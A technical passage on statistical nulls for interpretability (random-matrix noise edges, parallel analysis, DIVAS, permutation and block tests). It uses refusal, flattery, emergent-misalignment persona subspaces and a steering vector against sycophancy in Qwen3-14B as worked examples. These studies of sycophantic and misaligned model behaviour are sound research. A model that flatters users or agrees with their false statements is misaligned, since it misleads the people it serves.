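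With d = 4,096 and n = 1,024, γ is 4. The sample covariance matrix of noise with a variance of 1 then has 3,072 eigenvalues of zero and 1,024 eigenvalues between 1 and 9, so the leading component appears to have nine times its true variance. Centring the data hardly matters here because it adds at most one more zero eigenvalue, according to *Cleaning large correlation matrices* (2016).

*Cleaning large correlation matrices* also derives the average squared eigenvalue of a sample covariance, which implies a simple correction for the participation ratio (PR):

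1/PR(sample) ≈ 1/PR(true) + 1/n.

In the example, sampling noise lowers the ratio from 4,096 to 819. If the true ratio were 50, the sample ratio would be 48, so the correction matters mainly for nearly isotropic data or very small samples.

### Choosing k before measuring overlap

The law leads to a procedure for choosing the dimension of each subspace:

1. Estimate the noise variance σ². One robust method is to divide the median nonzero eigenvalue by the median that the law predicts for σ² = 1. For γ = 4 the predicted median is about 3.7, so an observed median of 7.4 implies that σ² is 2.
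2. Calculate the upper edge, σ²(1 + √γ)². Here it is 18.
3. Keep the components with eigenvalues above the edge. Their number is k.
4. Fix k for each dataset, and only then compute the overlap.

*Data Integration Via Analysis of Subspaces (DIVAS)* (Prothero, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for finding structure that several datasets share. It estimates the noise level from the median, which a few strong components barely change, although they would raise an average.

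The largest noise eigenvalue fluctuates slightly around the edge. Nishikawa, Shimizu and Hashiguchi (2025), in *Evaluating Singular Value Thresholds for DNN Weight Matrices*, therefore add a margin based on the Tracy–Widom distribution, which describes these fluctuations. With their settings, the margin raises the threshold in the example only from 9 to about 9.02, but it matters more for small matrices.

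Fixing k first matters because the overlap score depends on it. A researcher who tries many values and reports the one with the highest overlap would have to repeat that search in every run of the null model. The common rule of keeping enough components to explain 95% of the variance avoids this search, but it doesn't exclude noise. In the pure-noise example, it keeps about 880 of the 1,024 components. The subspaces kept from two independent samples would overlap by 0.21, with a largest cosine of about 0.82.

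Extra noise components can also hide real sharing. If two concepts share two directions exactly and a researcher keeps ten components for each, eight of them noise, the score is only about 0.2.

### How strong a direction must be, and how far its estimate tilts

Now suppose the data also contain one real direction. Donoho, Gavish and Johnstone (2013) describe this case in *Optimal Shrinkage of Eigenvalues in the Spiked Covariance Model*. Let ℓ be the variance along the real direction, in units of the noise variance, so that every other direction has a variance of 1. In a large sample, the direction stands out from the noise only if

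ℓ > 1 + √γ.

Below this threshold, the largest sample eigenvalue stays at the noise edge, and the leading component is nearly orthogonal to the real direction. The threshold in *Inference of principal components of noisy correlation matrices with prior information* (2016) implies that the sample must contain more than d/(ℓ − 1)² inputs to detect the direction. In 4,096 dimensions, finding a direction with twice the noise variance takes more than 4,096 inputs, and finding one with 1.5 times the noise variance takes more than 16,384.

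Above the threshold, the sample eigenvalue is too large:

λ = ℓ + γℓ/(ℓ − 1).

The estimated direction also tilts away from the real one. The squared cosine between them is

c² = (1 − γ/(ℓ − 1)²) / (1 + γ/(ℓ − 1)).

Donoho and colleagues state these results for γ up to 1, and *Cleaning large correlation matrices* gives the same formulas for larger γ. *A Guide for Sparse PCA* writes c² as (ω² − γ)/(ω² + γω), where ω = ℓ − 1. The guide calls this expression the cosine of the angle, but it is the squared cosine.

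With γ = 4 and ℓ = 5, the sample eigenvalue is 10, just above the noise edge of 9. The squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is 0.75/2 = 0.375, so they are about 52 degrees apart.

Two estimates from independent samples are even further apart. Each estimate has a component of length c along the real direction and a remainder in a random perpendicular direction. The two remainders are nearly orthogonal, so the cosine between the estimates is c × c = 0.375. The overlap score is the square of this cosine, or 0.14, even though both samples contain the same direction. The table shows how the result depends on the number of inputs, for ℓ = 5 and d = 4,096.

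| Inputs (n) | γ | Noise edge | Eigenvalue of the real direction in the sample | Cosine between two independent estimates | Overlap score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 | 25 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 512 | 8 | 14.7 | 15 | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| 1,024 | 4 | 9 | 10 | 0.375 | 0.14 |
| 4,096 | 1 | 4 | 6.25 | 0.75 | 0.56 |
| 16,384 | 0.25 | 2.25 | 5.3 | 0.93 | 0.86 |

A low overlap therefore need not mean that two concepts have different directions. A researcher can estimate the expected loss from the observed eigenvalues by inverting the formula for λ:

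ℓ = [(λ + 1 − γ) + √((λ + 1 − γ)² − 4λ)] / 2.

For λ = 10 and γ = 4, this gives (7 + 3)/2 = 5. If the cosine between two concepts' estimated directions is 0.30, and identical true directions would give estimates with a cosine of 0.375, the cosine between the true directions is about 0.30/0.375 = 0.80. Comparing estimates from separate halves of the data measures the same reduction in cosine without assuming this model.

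These formulas describe the limit of large matrices, but they can be accurate for small ones. Nishikawa and colleagues tested a closely related formula on simulated 100 × 200 matrices, each the sum of a two-dimensional signal and random noise. The average squared cosines in the simulations were 0.940 and 0.859, close to the formula's values of 0.939 and 0.860.

The edge and the tilt formula apply to principal components. A difference of means also tilts, but by a different amount. With m inputs in each group, sampling noise adds a vector with a squared length of about 2dσ²/m, so the squared cosine with the real difference is

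|Δμ|² / (|Δμ|² + 2dσ²/m).

When a direction is estimated as the difference between two group means, with 512 inputs per group, 4,096 dimensions and independent noise of variance σ² in each dimension, the noise in the estimate has an expected squared length of 16σ². If the true means are 4σ apart, the squared cosine between the estimated and true directions is about 0.5.

### A null for eigenvalues, not for angles

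An eigenvalue above the upper Marchenko–Pastur edge is evidence that a component is more than isotropic noise. It doesn't show that a component from another dataset should point the same way, or how closely two unrelated components would align. For pure isotropic noise, the components have uniformly random orientations, so the uniform null already gives the distribution of the angles between them.

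A Marchenko–Pastur edge works as a threshold for the cosines of the principal angles only when the subspaces are small relative to the space containing them. These cosines are the singular values of AᵀB, where the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases for the two subspaces. If the entries of AᵀB were independent noise with variance 1/d, the largest cosine would be about (√k + √l)/√d for subspaces of dimensions k and l in a d-dimensional space. The entries are not independent, however, because the columns of A and B are orthonormal. For two 250-dimensional subspaces of a 500-dimensional space, the formula gives 1.41, but a cosine cannot exceed 1.

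Anisotropy alone can make two components overlap even when both exceed the Marchenko–Pastur edge, so a researcher still needs the covariance-matched null or another suitable control to show that the overlap is meaningful.

Random-matrix theory also has results about the angles between eigenvectors, but their null hypothesis is complete sharing. *On the overlaps between eigenvectors of correlated random matrices* (Bun, Bouchaud and Potters, 2016) derives the expected squared cosine between any eigenvector of one sample covariance and any eigenvector of another, when the two samples are independent and have the same true covariance. This expected overlap depends only on the sample sizes and the distribution of the sample eigenvalues, so a researcher can compute it without knowing the true covariance. Bun and colleagues propose using it to test whether two samples have the same covariance. Under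 this null hypothesis, the predicted overlap is a ceiling, and a value below it is evidence that the two covariances differ.

In their result, the expected squared cosine between two sample eigenvectors is a sum over all the true eigenvectors. Each term is the true eigenvector's expected squared cosine with the first sample eigenvector multiplied by its expected squared cosine with the second. For a single strong direction, this reduces to the c² × c² of the previous example. For components inside the noise range, it stays close to 1/d. One of their examples has 500 dimensions, 1,000 inputs, and true eigenvalues with a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.05. Two eigenvectors with a sample eigenvalue of 2.5 then have an expected squared cosine of about 0.0028, only 1.4 times the value for random directions. Individual components like these cannot be matched reliably between datasets, even when the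 true covariances are identical.

Bun and colleagues applied the test to the returns of 300 US stocks in two consecutive periods between 2004 and 2013. The eigenvectors with large eigenvalues did not match the prediction, which they attributed to real changes in the market. Correlated or heavy-tailed returns reduce the information in a sample, so they repeated the calculation with an effective ratio of dimensions to observations of 0.55 instead of 0.5, and the mismatch remained.

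*Eigenvector overlaps of sample covariance matrices with intersecting time periods* (Riabov, Tikhonov and Bouchaud, 2025) extends the theory to samples that share some observations. Its formula closely matched Gaussian data simulated with stock correlations, except at the largest eigenvalues. Interpretability researchers usually compare these leading components, so simulation is safer than the formula. Riabov and colleagues also warn that small samples can make the covariance appear to change when it hasn't, especially when the data have heavy tails.

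Shared observations are a practical problem in interpretability because researchers often compare several concepts with the same set of neutral prompts. Suppose three equally large sets of prompts, for refusal, flattery and neutral requests, have the same true mean activation. The differences in sample means, refusal minus neutral and flattery minus neutral, are then only sampling noise. The noise in the neutral mean enters both differences and makes up half the variance of each, so their cosine is about 0.5. Using separate neutral prompts for each concept removes this artefact.

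### Correlated tokens, unequal variances and heavy tails

The noise edge depends on the number of independent inputs, and tokens from the same text are not independent. Suppose 1,024 tokens come from 64 texts and, as an extreme case, all 16 tokens from a text have the same activation. The sample then contains only 64 independent activations, so γ is 64 instead of 4. The nonzero eigenvalues of unit-variance noise lie between 49 and 81, all above the edge of 9 calculated with γ = 4. Real tokens are less strongly correlated, but the calculated edge is still too low. The simplest remedy is to use one activation per text, or an average over each text.

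Nadaf's study of emergent misalignment estimates persona subspaces from 288 difference vectors per domain, but these come from only 12 questions, and vectors for the same question at different layers are not independent. In 5,120 dimensions, the upper Marchenko–Pastur edge would be about 27σ² for 288 independent vectors and 469σ² for 12. The leading persona direction, with over 40% of the total squared length, would probably pass either threshold, but the weaker directions might not.

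Unequal coordinate variances can also produce false components. For independent coordinates with variances μ₁, …, μ_d, the dual form of the Marchenko–Pastur equation in *Cleaning large correlation matrices* gives the upper edge as the smallest value of

1/ω + γ · average of μᵢ/(1 − μᵢω)

for ω between 0 and 1/μ_max, where μ_max is the largest variance. With equal variances, this reduces to the usual formula.

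For example, suppose that the 4,096 coordinates are independent, and that 41 of them have a variance of 20 and the rest have a variance of 1. With 1,024 inputs, the formula puts the edge at about 33. Under the usual edge of 9, 41 components would count as signal, with eigenvalues from about 17 to 33, although no two coordinates are correlated. These components lie mostly along the 41 high-variance coordinates. A second dataset from the same network would produce similar components, and the two 41-dimensional subspaces would overlap by roughly 0.65, compared with 0.01 under the uniform null. Standardising each coordinate removes this particular artefact.

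Standardising the coordinates doesn't make them independent, however. The eigenvalues of real activations often decline gradually, with no clear gap between signal and noise. Hundreds of components may then exceed the Marchenko–Pastur edge because of the network's general anisotropy, even if few of them are related to the concept under study.

With heavy-tailed noise, a single extreme value can create a spurious component. With 1,024 inputs and unit-variance noise, one value of 100 in one coordinate adds 100²/1,024, or about 9.8, to that coordinate's variance, which is enough by itself to lift an eigenvalue above 9.

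### How well the law fits trained weights

Researchers also apply the law to weight matrices, where γ is the ratio of the matrix's two dimensions. Before training, the weights are usually independent random numbers, so the law should fit. Training may leave most of this randomness in place and add a few strong directions, or it may change the whole spectrum.

Nishikawa and colleagues tested the approach on three image classifiers: a multilayer perceptron, LeNet and AlexNet. They estimated the noise level in two ways and counted the singular values above the resulting thresholds. In AlexNet's second fully connected layer, only 10 or 11 of 4,096 singular values passed, whichever method and training dataset they used. The perceptron's first layer was less clear-cut:

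| Training data | Total singular values | Kept by the first method | Kept by the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1,024 | 51 | 47 |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 1,024 | 226 | 260 |

The law fitted the networks trained on CIFAR-10 less well. The two methods differed by 34 components, which barely affected the estimated accuracy of the retained directions (0.97 out of 1 for both). The difference would matter more for a claim of sharing, because the expected overlap of random subspaces in a 1,024-dimensional space rises from 0.22 to 0.25 when their dimension k increases from 226 to 260.

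These networks were favourable cases, because Nishikawa and colleagues chose models for which an earlier study had rejected heavy-tailed spectra. *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks* (Hadfield, 2026) summarises evidence that the best-performing pretrained models have heavy-tailed spectra in all their layers. On this account, strong directions first separate from the random bulk during training, and the largest eigenvalues later follow a power law. A power law has no natural edge, so any cutoff between signal and noise is partly arbitrary.

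The fit can also vary within one network. Berlyand and colleagues show two matrices from the same vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The fitted bulk contains 99.73% of the spectrum in one, with a fitting error of 0.01, and 73% in the other, with an error of 0.74. They also don't treat every direction below the edge as noise. When they removed half the weights, a method that used the edge directly reached an accuracy of 82.57%, while one that used the fit only as a guide and later restored useful weights reached 83.27%. The difference in accuracy is small, but together these results are a reason to check the fit for each layer and not to assume that components below the edge are only noise.

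### Parallel analysis

Parallel analysis replaces the theoretical edge with a simulated one. The psychologist John Horn proposed it in 1965, using random data with the same numbers of rows and columns as the real data. A later version shuffles the real data instead:

1. Shuffle each column of the activation table separately, as in the coordinate-permuted null.
2. Compute the eigenvalues of the shuffled data, and repeat this many times.
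3. Compare the largest real eigenvalue with, say, the 95th percentile of the largest shuffled eigenvalues, the second largest with the second largest, and so on.
4. Stop at the first component that fails. The number of components before it is k.

This version doesn't require an estimate of σ², and it preserves each coordinate's variance and extreme values. In the example with 41 noisy coordinates, the shuffled data would have the same 41 large eigenvalues, so parallel analysis would not count them as correlated structure. Prothero and colleagues note that JIVE, an earlier method for finding structure shared by several datasets, also uses a permutation test to choose the number of components.

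Shuffling single tokens does not solve the problem of correlated tokens, because it removes the correlations from the null data but not from the real data. The eigenvalues of the shuffled data are then too small, so too many components pass.

A very strong component can cause the opposite error, which statisticians call shadowing. Suppose one direction holds 80% of the variance and involves all coordinates about equally. Shuffling preserves each coordinate's full variance, so the shuffled noise has about five times the variance of the real noise. With γ = 4, this raises the edge from 9 to 45 in units of the real noise variance. A second real direction with ℓ = 20 would have a sample eigenvalue of about 24, which is well above the true edge but would fail the test. Removing the strongest component and repeating the analysis reduces the problem.

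Parallel analysis also can't detect a direction that lies along a single coordinate, because the shuffle preserves the variance of each coordinate. A massive activation would therefore look like noise, even if it is important to the network.

### The perturbation and random-direction bounds of DIVAS

All these rules select components by size. DIVAS also asks how accurately the data determine their directions. It treats each dataset as a low-dimensional signal plus noise, selects components with the Marchenko–Pastur edge, and then computes two angles:

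- The perturbation bound is the largest angle one would expect between the real signal subspace and its estimate. Prothero and colleagues find it by simulation. They give the estimated signal a random orientation, add noise, estimate the subspace again and record the largest principal angle between the known subspace and the new estimate. After 400 repetitions, they take a high percentile, such as the 95th.
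- The random-direction bound is a low percentile of the angles between a fixed subspace of the estimated dimension and uniformly random directions.

A direction may belong to a dataset's signal if its angle to the estimated subspace is within the perturbation bound, and it is a candidate for shared structure if this holds in several datasets. If the angle plus an allowance for estimation error exceeds the random-direction bound, we cannot use the data to distinguish the direction from an arbitrary one.

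Prothero and colleagues get the noise for the simulation by subtracting the estimated signal from the data. This leaves too little variance along the signal directions, so they fill in the missing variance with random values from the Marchenko–Pastur distribution.

For a weak signal, a direction could satisfy both conditions and appear to be both part of the signal and arbitrary. DIVAS prevents this by dropping components until the perturbation bound is at most half the random-direction bound. Prothero and colleagues use a stricter fraction of 0.38 in their applications. The direction with ℓ = 5 and γ = 4 would fail this stricter test. Its estimate tilts by 52 degrees, while the random-direction bound for a single direction in 4,096 dimensions is about 88 degrees, so a fraction of 0.38 allows a tilt of at most 34 degrees. A component can therefore exceed the Marchenko–Pastur edge and still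 be estimated too poorly for a comparison of angles.

*Multi-faceted Neuroimaging Data Integration via Analysis of Subspaces* (Ackerman, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) applied DIVAS to data on brain connectivity, genetics, cognition and substance use from 375 unrelated people. It repeated the analysis on 377 others, most of them close relatives of the first group. In 9 of the 11 subspaces that both analyses found, most principal angles were below the random-direction bound. For brain connectivity, 137 of 156 angles were below it.

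This is far more than random orientations would produce. The signal in functional connectivity, one of the two kinds of connectivity measured, has 109 dimensions in a space of 3,591. With these dimensions, the fifth percentile of the random angles is about 79 degrees. Two random 27-dimensional subspaces, the size of the largest shared one, would have a smallest angle of about 80 degrees, so hardly any of their angles would fall below the 79-degree bound.

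But the random-direction bound is a form of the uniform null. DIVAS assumes that the angles between signal and estimate don't depend on the signal's orientation, which holds if the noise is isotropic. Connectivity measurements probably vary along similar directions in any two groups of people, and this alone could bring many angles below the bound. Network activations have the same problem, so a researcher studying them could replace the random-direction bound with one from the covariance-matched null. The researcher could keep the perturbation bound as a measure of estimation error, preferably using simulated noise that matches the activations' covariance.

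## Permutation tests: what to shuffle and what each shuffle tests

The nulls so far replace the real activations, or the noise in them, with something simpler, such as a Gaussian with the same covariance. A permutation test keeps the real activations and shuffles only the information that ties them to a concept. It doesn't require a model of how activations are distributed, but the researcher has to justify treating the shuffled versions as equally likely.

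### Shuffling one concept's labels

Suppose a researcher claims that the directions for refusal and flattery coincide in one network. Each concept has its own dataset of activations, labelled by whether the concept is present. The test has five steps:

1. Compute the refusal direction u from the first dataset and hold it fixed.
2. Compute the flattery direction from the second dataset and record its cosine with u.
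3. Shuffle the labels in the flattery dataset, keeping the number of positive and negative labels the same.
4. Rebuild the flattery direction from the shuffled labels with the same pipeline, and record its cosine with u.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 K times and compare the real cosine with the K shuffled ones.

The shuffled groups still consist of real activations. The difference between their averages is sampling noise, which is largest in the directions where the activations vary most. If Σ is the covariance of the whole flattery dataset, a typical shuffled cosine is

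√(uᵀΣu / tr(Σ)).

The fraction under the root is the share of the dataset's variance along u. If u accounts for 25% of the variance, the typical cosine is 0.5, and a real cosine of 0.4 is unremarkable. If u accounts for 0.1%, the typical cosine is 0.03, and a real cosine of 0.4 is more than twelve times as large. The test adjusts for this share without requiring an estimate of Σ, but anisotropy still causes problems. If a massive activation dominates the variance and u points along it, nearly every shuffled direction will line up with u or its opposite.

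Rebuilding the direction after each shuffle also accounts for the extraction method. The noise in probe weights follows the inverse of the within-class covariance, and a probe retrained on shuffled labels reproduces this pattern. But the researcher must repeat every step that used the labels, including any choice of layer or regularisation. In *Same Evidence, Different Target*, Kong and Li (2026) trained linear classifiers on the activations of three language models to predict how a piece of evidence bears on a causal question. They refitted the classifier after every shuffle, and they also repeated the tuning in the test where they had tuned the regularisation.

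The null hypothesis is that the flattery labels are unrelated to the activations. Rejecting it shows that the flattery direction lies closer to u than the directions from random splits of the same data. The directions for other real concepts might lie just as close.

The test result also depends on the choice of statistic. The cosine measures how much of the flattery difference lies along u, relative to its total length. The plain dot product of u with the difference of means measures only how far apart the two class means are along u, so with enough data a test based on it can detect a trivial difference. With 5,000 examples per class, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations along u is five standard errors from zero, even if nearly all of the flattery difference lies in other directions.

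### The hypothesis behind each shuffle

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* points out that different ways of randomising a network answer different questions, and the same is true of different shuffles.

| What the researcher shuffles | What stays the same | Null hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Concept labels across examples | Every activation | The labels are unrelated to the activations |
| Signs of the differences within matched pairs | The content of each pair | Either member of a pair could equally well have been the positive one |
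| Dataset labels, which record the concept each example belongs to | Each example's positive or negative label | Both concepts have the same direction |
| Group labels across finished directions or subspaces | Every overlap between them | The grouping is unrelated to the overlaps |
| Each coordinate's values across inputs | The distribution of values in each coordinate | The coordinates vary independently |
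| The entries of one finished direction | The sizes of the entries | The two directions' large entries fall in unrelated positions |

Matched prompts allow a sign shuffle. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the negative activation from the positive one, flips the sign of the difference with probability one half, and then averages the results across pairs. The observed direction is the same as in a label shuffle because, as *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) points out, a difference of means does not depend on how the examples are paired, but the null distribution does. Suppose half the variance in the activations lies along a topic axis, both prompts in each pair have the same topic, and u points along this axis. Shuffling labels freely gives a typical cosine of 0.71 with u, while flipping signs gives almost zero because the topic cancels within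 each pair. The topic also cancels in the real direction, so the sign shuffle is the appropriate one here.

Sign flips can't test every kind of subspace. Nadaf's persona subspaces are spanned by the leading singular vectors of uncentred difference vectors. Replacing a difference d with −d leaves ddᵀ unchanged, so every shuffle would return the same subspace and the p-value would be 1. Sharma and colleagues centre the differences first, which removes their average. After random flips the average is close to zero, so centring no longer removes the concept's mean direction, and the shuffled subspaces may contain a direction that the real ones exclude.

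Shuffling group labels tests whether directions overlap more within groups than between them. It leaves the overlaps unchanged, so it allows for any anisotropy that affects all pairs equally. Nadaf compared persona with style and topic this way. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, used it to study whether language models describe their attitude to risk and act on it through separate directions. They compared two directions built from a model's own choices in gambling tasks with five built from descriptions of personality. In four models, the mean absolute cosine was 0.35 to 0.53 higher within groups than between them.

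All four models gave p = 0.049, which is about the lowest value possible. There are only 21 ways to choose two directions out of seven, so p can't fall below 1/21, or about 0.048. Kocielnik and colleagues therefore advise against treating the p-value as evidence and rely on the size and consistency of the gap. Combining the four models would not help much, because the same seven methods produced the directions in each. Relabelling the methods in all the models at once still gives only 21 arrangements. The grouping also matches how the researchers built the directions, so similar source material could produce some of the gap.

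The last two rows of the table concern coordinates. The shuffle across inputs is Quigley's coordinate-permuted null. Shuffling the entries of a computed direction is easier, but it is a poor test of whether two concepts are related. If the same massive activation gives both directions an entry of 0.9 in one coordinate, their cosine is at least 0.62. Shuffling the entries of one direction almost always separates the two large entries, so the real cosine looks highly significant even when it reflects only the massive activation.

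The order of the coordinates in a weight matrix may be arbitrary. *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training* (2026) notes that reordering the hidden neurons of a feed-forward block does not change what the block computes, provided that its input and output weights are reordered together. If a coordinate-by-coordinate similarity falls after such a shuffle, it depends on the neurons' order. High similarity may show that a fine-tuned model has kept the order of its base model, but two blocks could compute the same function and still score low.

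### One cosine, two opposite tests

Suppose the refusal and flattery directions have a cosine of 0.60. Shuffling the flattery labels gives cosines centred on zero with a standard deviation of 0.2, so 0.60 is well above chance. A second test pools the two datasets and shuffles which examples belong to refusal and which to flattery, keeping each example's positive or negative label. Each shuffled dataset is a similar mixture of both concepts, so the two rebuilt directions nearly coincide, with cosines around 0.95. The real cosine is lower than nearly all of these, so a test for unusually high values gives a p-value close to 1.

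The second test's null hypothesis is that the concepts have the same direction, and the low cosine is evidence against that. The directions could still be related without being identical, so the two results are compatible. The second shuffle also shows what cosine to expect from identical directions, given the noise. If the shuffled cosines had averaged 0.62, a real cosine of 0.60 would have been consistent with identical directions.

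In *Supervised Semantic Differential for Cross-Cultural Concept Analysis*, Sikora, Lenartowicz and Plisiecki (2026) use both tests on word embeddings. In Polish, English and French embeddings, they found the directions that best track people's ratings of how pleasant, how arousing and how controllable the meanings of words are. Other researchers had already rotated these embeddings into a common space, so directions from different languages can be compared by cosine. To test for alignment, Sikora and colleagues shuffled the ratings within each language and refitted both directions. To test for a difference, they pooled two languages and shuffled the language labels.

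The alignment test gave p < 0.001 for every rating and pair of languages, but the cosines varied. For English and Polish, the 95% intervals were 0.87 to 0.89 for pleasantness and 0.64 to 0.72 for control. Because these values are far from zero but not close to 1, the researchers also looked for words that account for the differences. They caution that the result of the difference test may depend on which words each list contains as well as on how speakers understand them.

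Restricting a shuffle can also change what it tests. Holmström and colleagues tested whether measures of sharing between languages predict how well a model transfers skills from one language to another. Across 21 models, one measure based on correlations between neurons had a rank correlation of 0.84 with transfer. Shuffling the transfer scores among all the models gave p = 0.0001, but shuffling them only within model families gave p = 0.405. The result across all models could come entirely from differences between families, such as their training data. The within-family result provides no evidence that the measure predicts transfer within a family, although a test with so few models per family may miss a real association.

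### When language data are not exchangeable

A permutation test is valid if the data are exchangeable, meaning that the shuffled and unshuffled data are equally likely when the null hypothesis is true. Winkler, Ridgway and colleagues (2014), in *Permutation inference for the general linear model*, describe two versions of this requirement. Permuting observations requires that their joint distribution be the same in any order, so their variances must be equal. Flipping signs requires independent errors distributed symmetrically around zero, but the variances may differ. Differences within matched pairs are symmetric around zero if the two members of each pair are exchangeable.

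*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (2025) describes a case where exchangeability holds. A researcher draws independent outputs from a model for one prompt, and the same number for an altered version of the prompt. If the alteration has no effect, all the outputs come from the same distribution, so their prompt labels are interchangeable. The test applies only to those two prompts. A hundred outputs from one prompt are closer to one observation than to a hundred when the claim is about prompts in general.

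*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* includes an experiment with 5,200 generations from only eight distinct prompts. Treating the generations as independent could make standard errors about 25 times too small, so Nadaf averages within each prompt before testing.

Less information is lost when outputs for the same prompt are weakly correlated. With m outputs per prompt and a correlation ρ between them, the variance of the overall mean is 1 + (m − 1)ρ times what it would be for independent outputs. *The Granularity Gap* (2026), a study of flattery in Gemini models, has 8,830 responses to 350 prompts, about 25 per prompt. If ρ were 0.17, for example, the variance would be about five times as large, and the responses would estimate the mean about as precisely as 1,700 independent ones.

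For directions, dependence between tokens from the same document can change the shape of the null distribution as well as the amount of noise. Suppose ten documents contain a concept, ten do not, and each supplies 50 tokens. Topics account for 20% of the variance between tokens, spread evenly over ten directions, and the rest varies independently across tokens over hundreds of other directions. One of the topic directions, u, holds 2% of the variance, so shuffling labels across individual tokens gives a direction with a typical cosine of 0.14 with u.

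However, averaging over 500 tokens per class removes most of the token-level noise but leaves the topic noise, because each class has only ten documents. Nearly all the noise in the real direction therefore lies in the ten topic directions, and its typical cosine with u is 0.30. If two unrelated concepts happened to have a cosine of 0.35, fewer than one in 100 token shuffles would reach that value, compared with about one in seven shuffles of whole documents.

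Prompts from the same template cause a similar problem. If all the positive examples come from one template and all the negative ones from another, the direction may represent the templates' wording, and no shuffle can separate this from the concept. If each template supplies both kinds of example, shuffling labels within each template controls for wording. *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* (2026) controls for word length in the same way, shuffling category labels only among words of similar length. The null distribution therefore preserves any tendency for words in the same category to have similar lengths.

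### Permuting whole blocks

The general remedy is to define blocks of dependent observations and shuffle in a way that preserves the dependence. There are two basic cases:

- If the label is the same throughout a block, such as a document, all its tokens receive a new label together.
- If the label varies within a block, such as a template that supplies positive and negative prompts, the labels move only within the block.

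*Same Evidence, Different Target* shuffles by block in a case where labels vary within blocks. Kong and Li trained their classifiers on 144 prompts from 18 study scenarios. For each shuffle, they drew one remapping of the label names per scenario and applied it to all the scenario's prompts. Prompts that shared a label within a scenario still shared one afterwards, but the labels no longer meant the same thing in every scenario. The real classifiers had a balanced accuracy of about 0.66 on separate test prompts, which exceeded the null for all three models.

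*Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) shuffles labels within blocks instead. It compares attention heads that retrieve information from earlier text with other heads. Heads in the same layer receive the same inputs, so each layer is a block, and labels are shuffled only among the heads in that layer. If the groups differ moderately but the p-value under this shuffle is not significant, a test that treats every head as independent may count the same evidence several times.

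Language datasets often have several levels, such as generations within prompts and prompts within templates. *Multi-level block permutation* (Winkler, Webster and colleagues, 2015) extends the method to nested blocks. For example, a researcher could keep all the generations for a prompt together and swap prompts only within the same template. Swapped blocks must have the same size and the same internal dependence. Documents rarely meet these conditions, so it is usually easier to average each document's activations and shuffle the averages. But if the documents have very different numbers of tokens, their averages have unequal variances and are only approximately exchangeable.

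Blocks reduce the number of possible shuffles. Twenty documents, ten per class, can be relabelled in 184,756 ways, which is ample. Six documents, three per class, allow only 20, so the smallest possible p-value is 0.05 even if each document has thousands of tokens. With sign flips, B blocks allow 2ᴮ arrangements, so the eight prompts in Nadaf's experiment allow 256. Restricting the shuffles can also reduce a test's power to detect a real effect, and extra tokens from the same few documents can't make up for this.

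### The smallest possible p-value

With K random shuffles, the p-value is again (1 + exceedances)/(K + 1), where an exceedance is a shuffled value at or above the real one. The added 1 counts the real arrangement. If the null hypothesis is true, the real value is equally likely to have any rank among the K + 1 values, so it is the highest with probability 1/(K + 1). Dividing exceedances by K would give a p-value of zero whenever the real value is the highest.

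*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows why this matters when researchers run many tests. With 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would have a p-value of exactly zero even if none had any effect, and no correction for multiple testing can raise a p-value of zero. Similarly, if a researcher tested all 1,024 attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B with 100 shuffles each, about ten heads would have a p-value of zero by chance.

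Correcting for several tests raises the smallest p-value a test can produce. The Holm method multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. *SteerCheck* compares a steering vector with three null families and requires a corrected p-value below 0.01. Its first screen had 100 draws per family, so the smallest possible corrected p-value was 3/101, or 0.030, and no vector could have passed. With 320 draws, it is 3/321, or 0.0093.

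Running m tests at level α requires at least m/α − 1 shuffles per test, which is 3,199 for 32 layers at the 0.01 level. Alternatively, one can record the highest value of the statistic across layers in each shuffle and compare every real value with these maxima, as Winkler and colleagues describe for brain images. A single set of shuffles then covers every layer and accounts for the correlations between layers. The statistic should have a similar null distribution in every layer, so cosines from layers with different anisotropy need rescaling first.

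Running more shuffles lowers the smallest possible p-value only until it reaches the limit set by the number of distinct arrangements. When there are few arrangements, a researcher can enumerate them, as *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone* does with all the sign flips of 12 blocks.

### Three nulls for one steering vector

In *SteerCheck*, Daming Luo, Christy Liang and Junyu Xuan tested a vector meant to stop Qwen3-14B from agreeing with users' false statements. They built the vector by averaging the differences in layer 28 activations across 128 matched pairs of answers. They then added it to the model's activations after the prompt and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct answer over the sycophantic one.

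The researchers drew 320 vectors from each of three null families. Isotropic vectors have uniformly random directions. PCA vectors have random directions within the eight leading principal components of the activations. Sign-randomised vectors are averages of the same 128 differences after random sign flips. They scaled each vector to change the model's predictions on unrelated prompts by about the same amount, because vectors of equal length can disturb a model to very different degrees.

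The real vector had an effect of 4.23. The table compares it with the three families.

| Null family | Standard deviation of the cosine with the real vector | Draws with a cosine above 0.5 | 95th percentile of the effect | Draws with at least the real effect | Corrected p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Isotropic | 0.014 | 0% | 2.35 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 |
| PCA | 0.338 | 7.8% | 3.84 | 0 of 320 | 0.0093 |
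| Sign-randomised | 0.577 | 25.3% | 4.12 | 4 of 320 | 0.0156 |

The vector passed against the first two families and narrowly failed against the third. Four exceedances in 320 draws are compatible with a true rate of about 0.3% to 3%, so the vector could pass or fail with another set of draws.

Cosines with the real vector help explain the pattern. Isotropic vectors are nearly perpendicular to it. A random vector within eight components has a typical cosine of 0.35 with any direction in their span, so the value of 0.338 implies that about 90% of the real vector's squared length lies in those components. The sign-randomised vectors often point in much the same direction as the real one, and the four that matched its effect had cosines of 0.80 to 0.93 with it. Across the sign-randomised vectors, the rank correlation between cosine and effect was 0.94.

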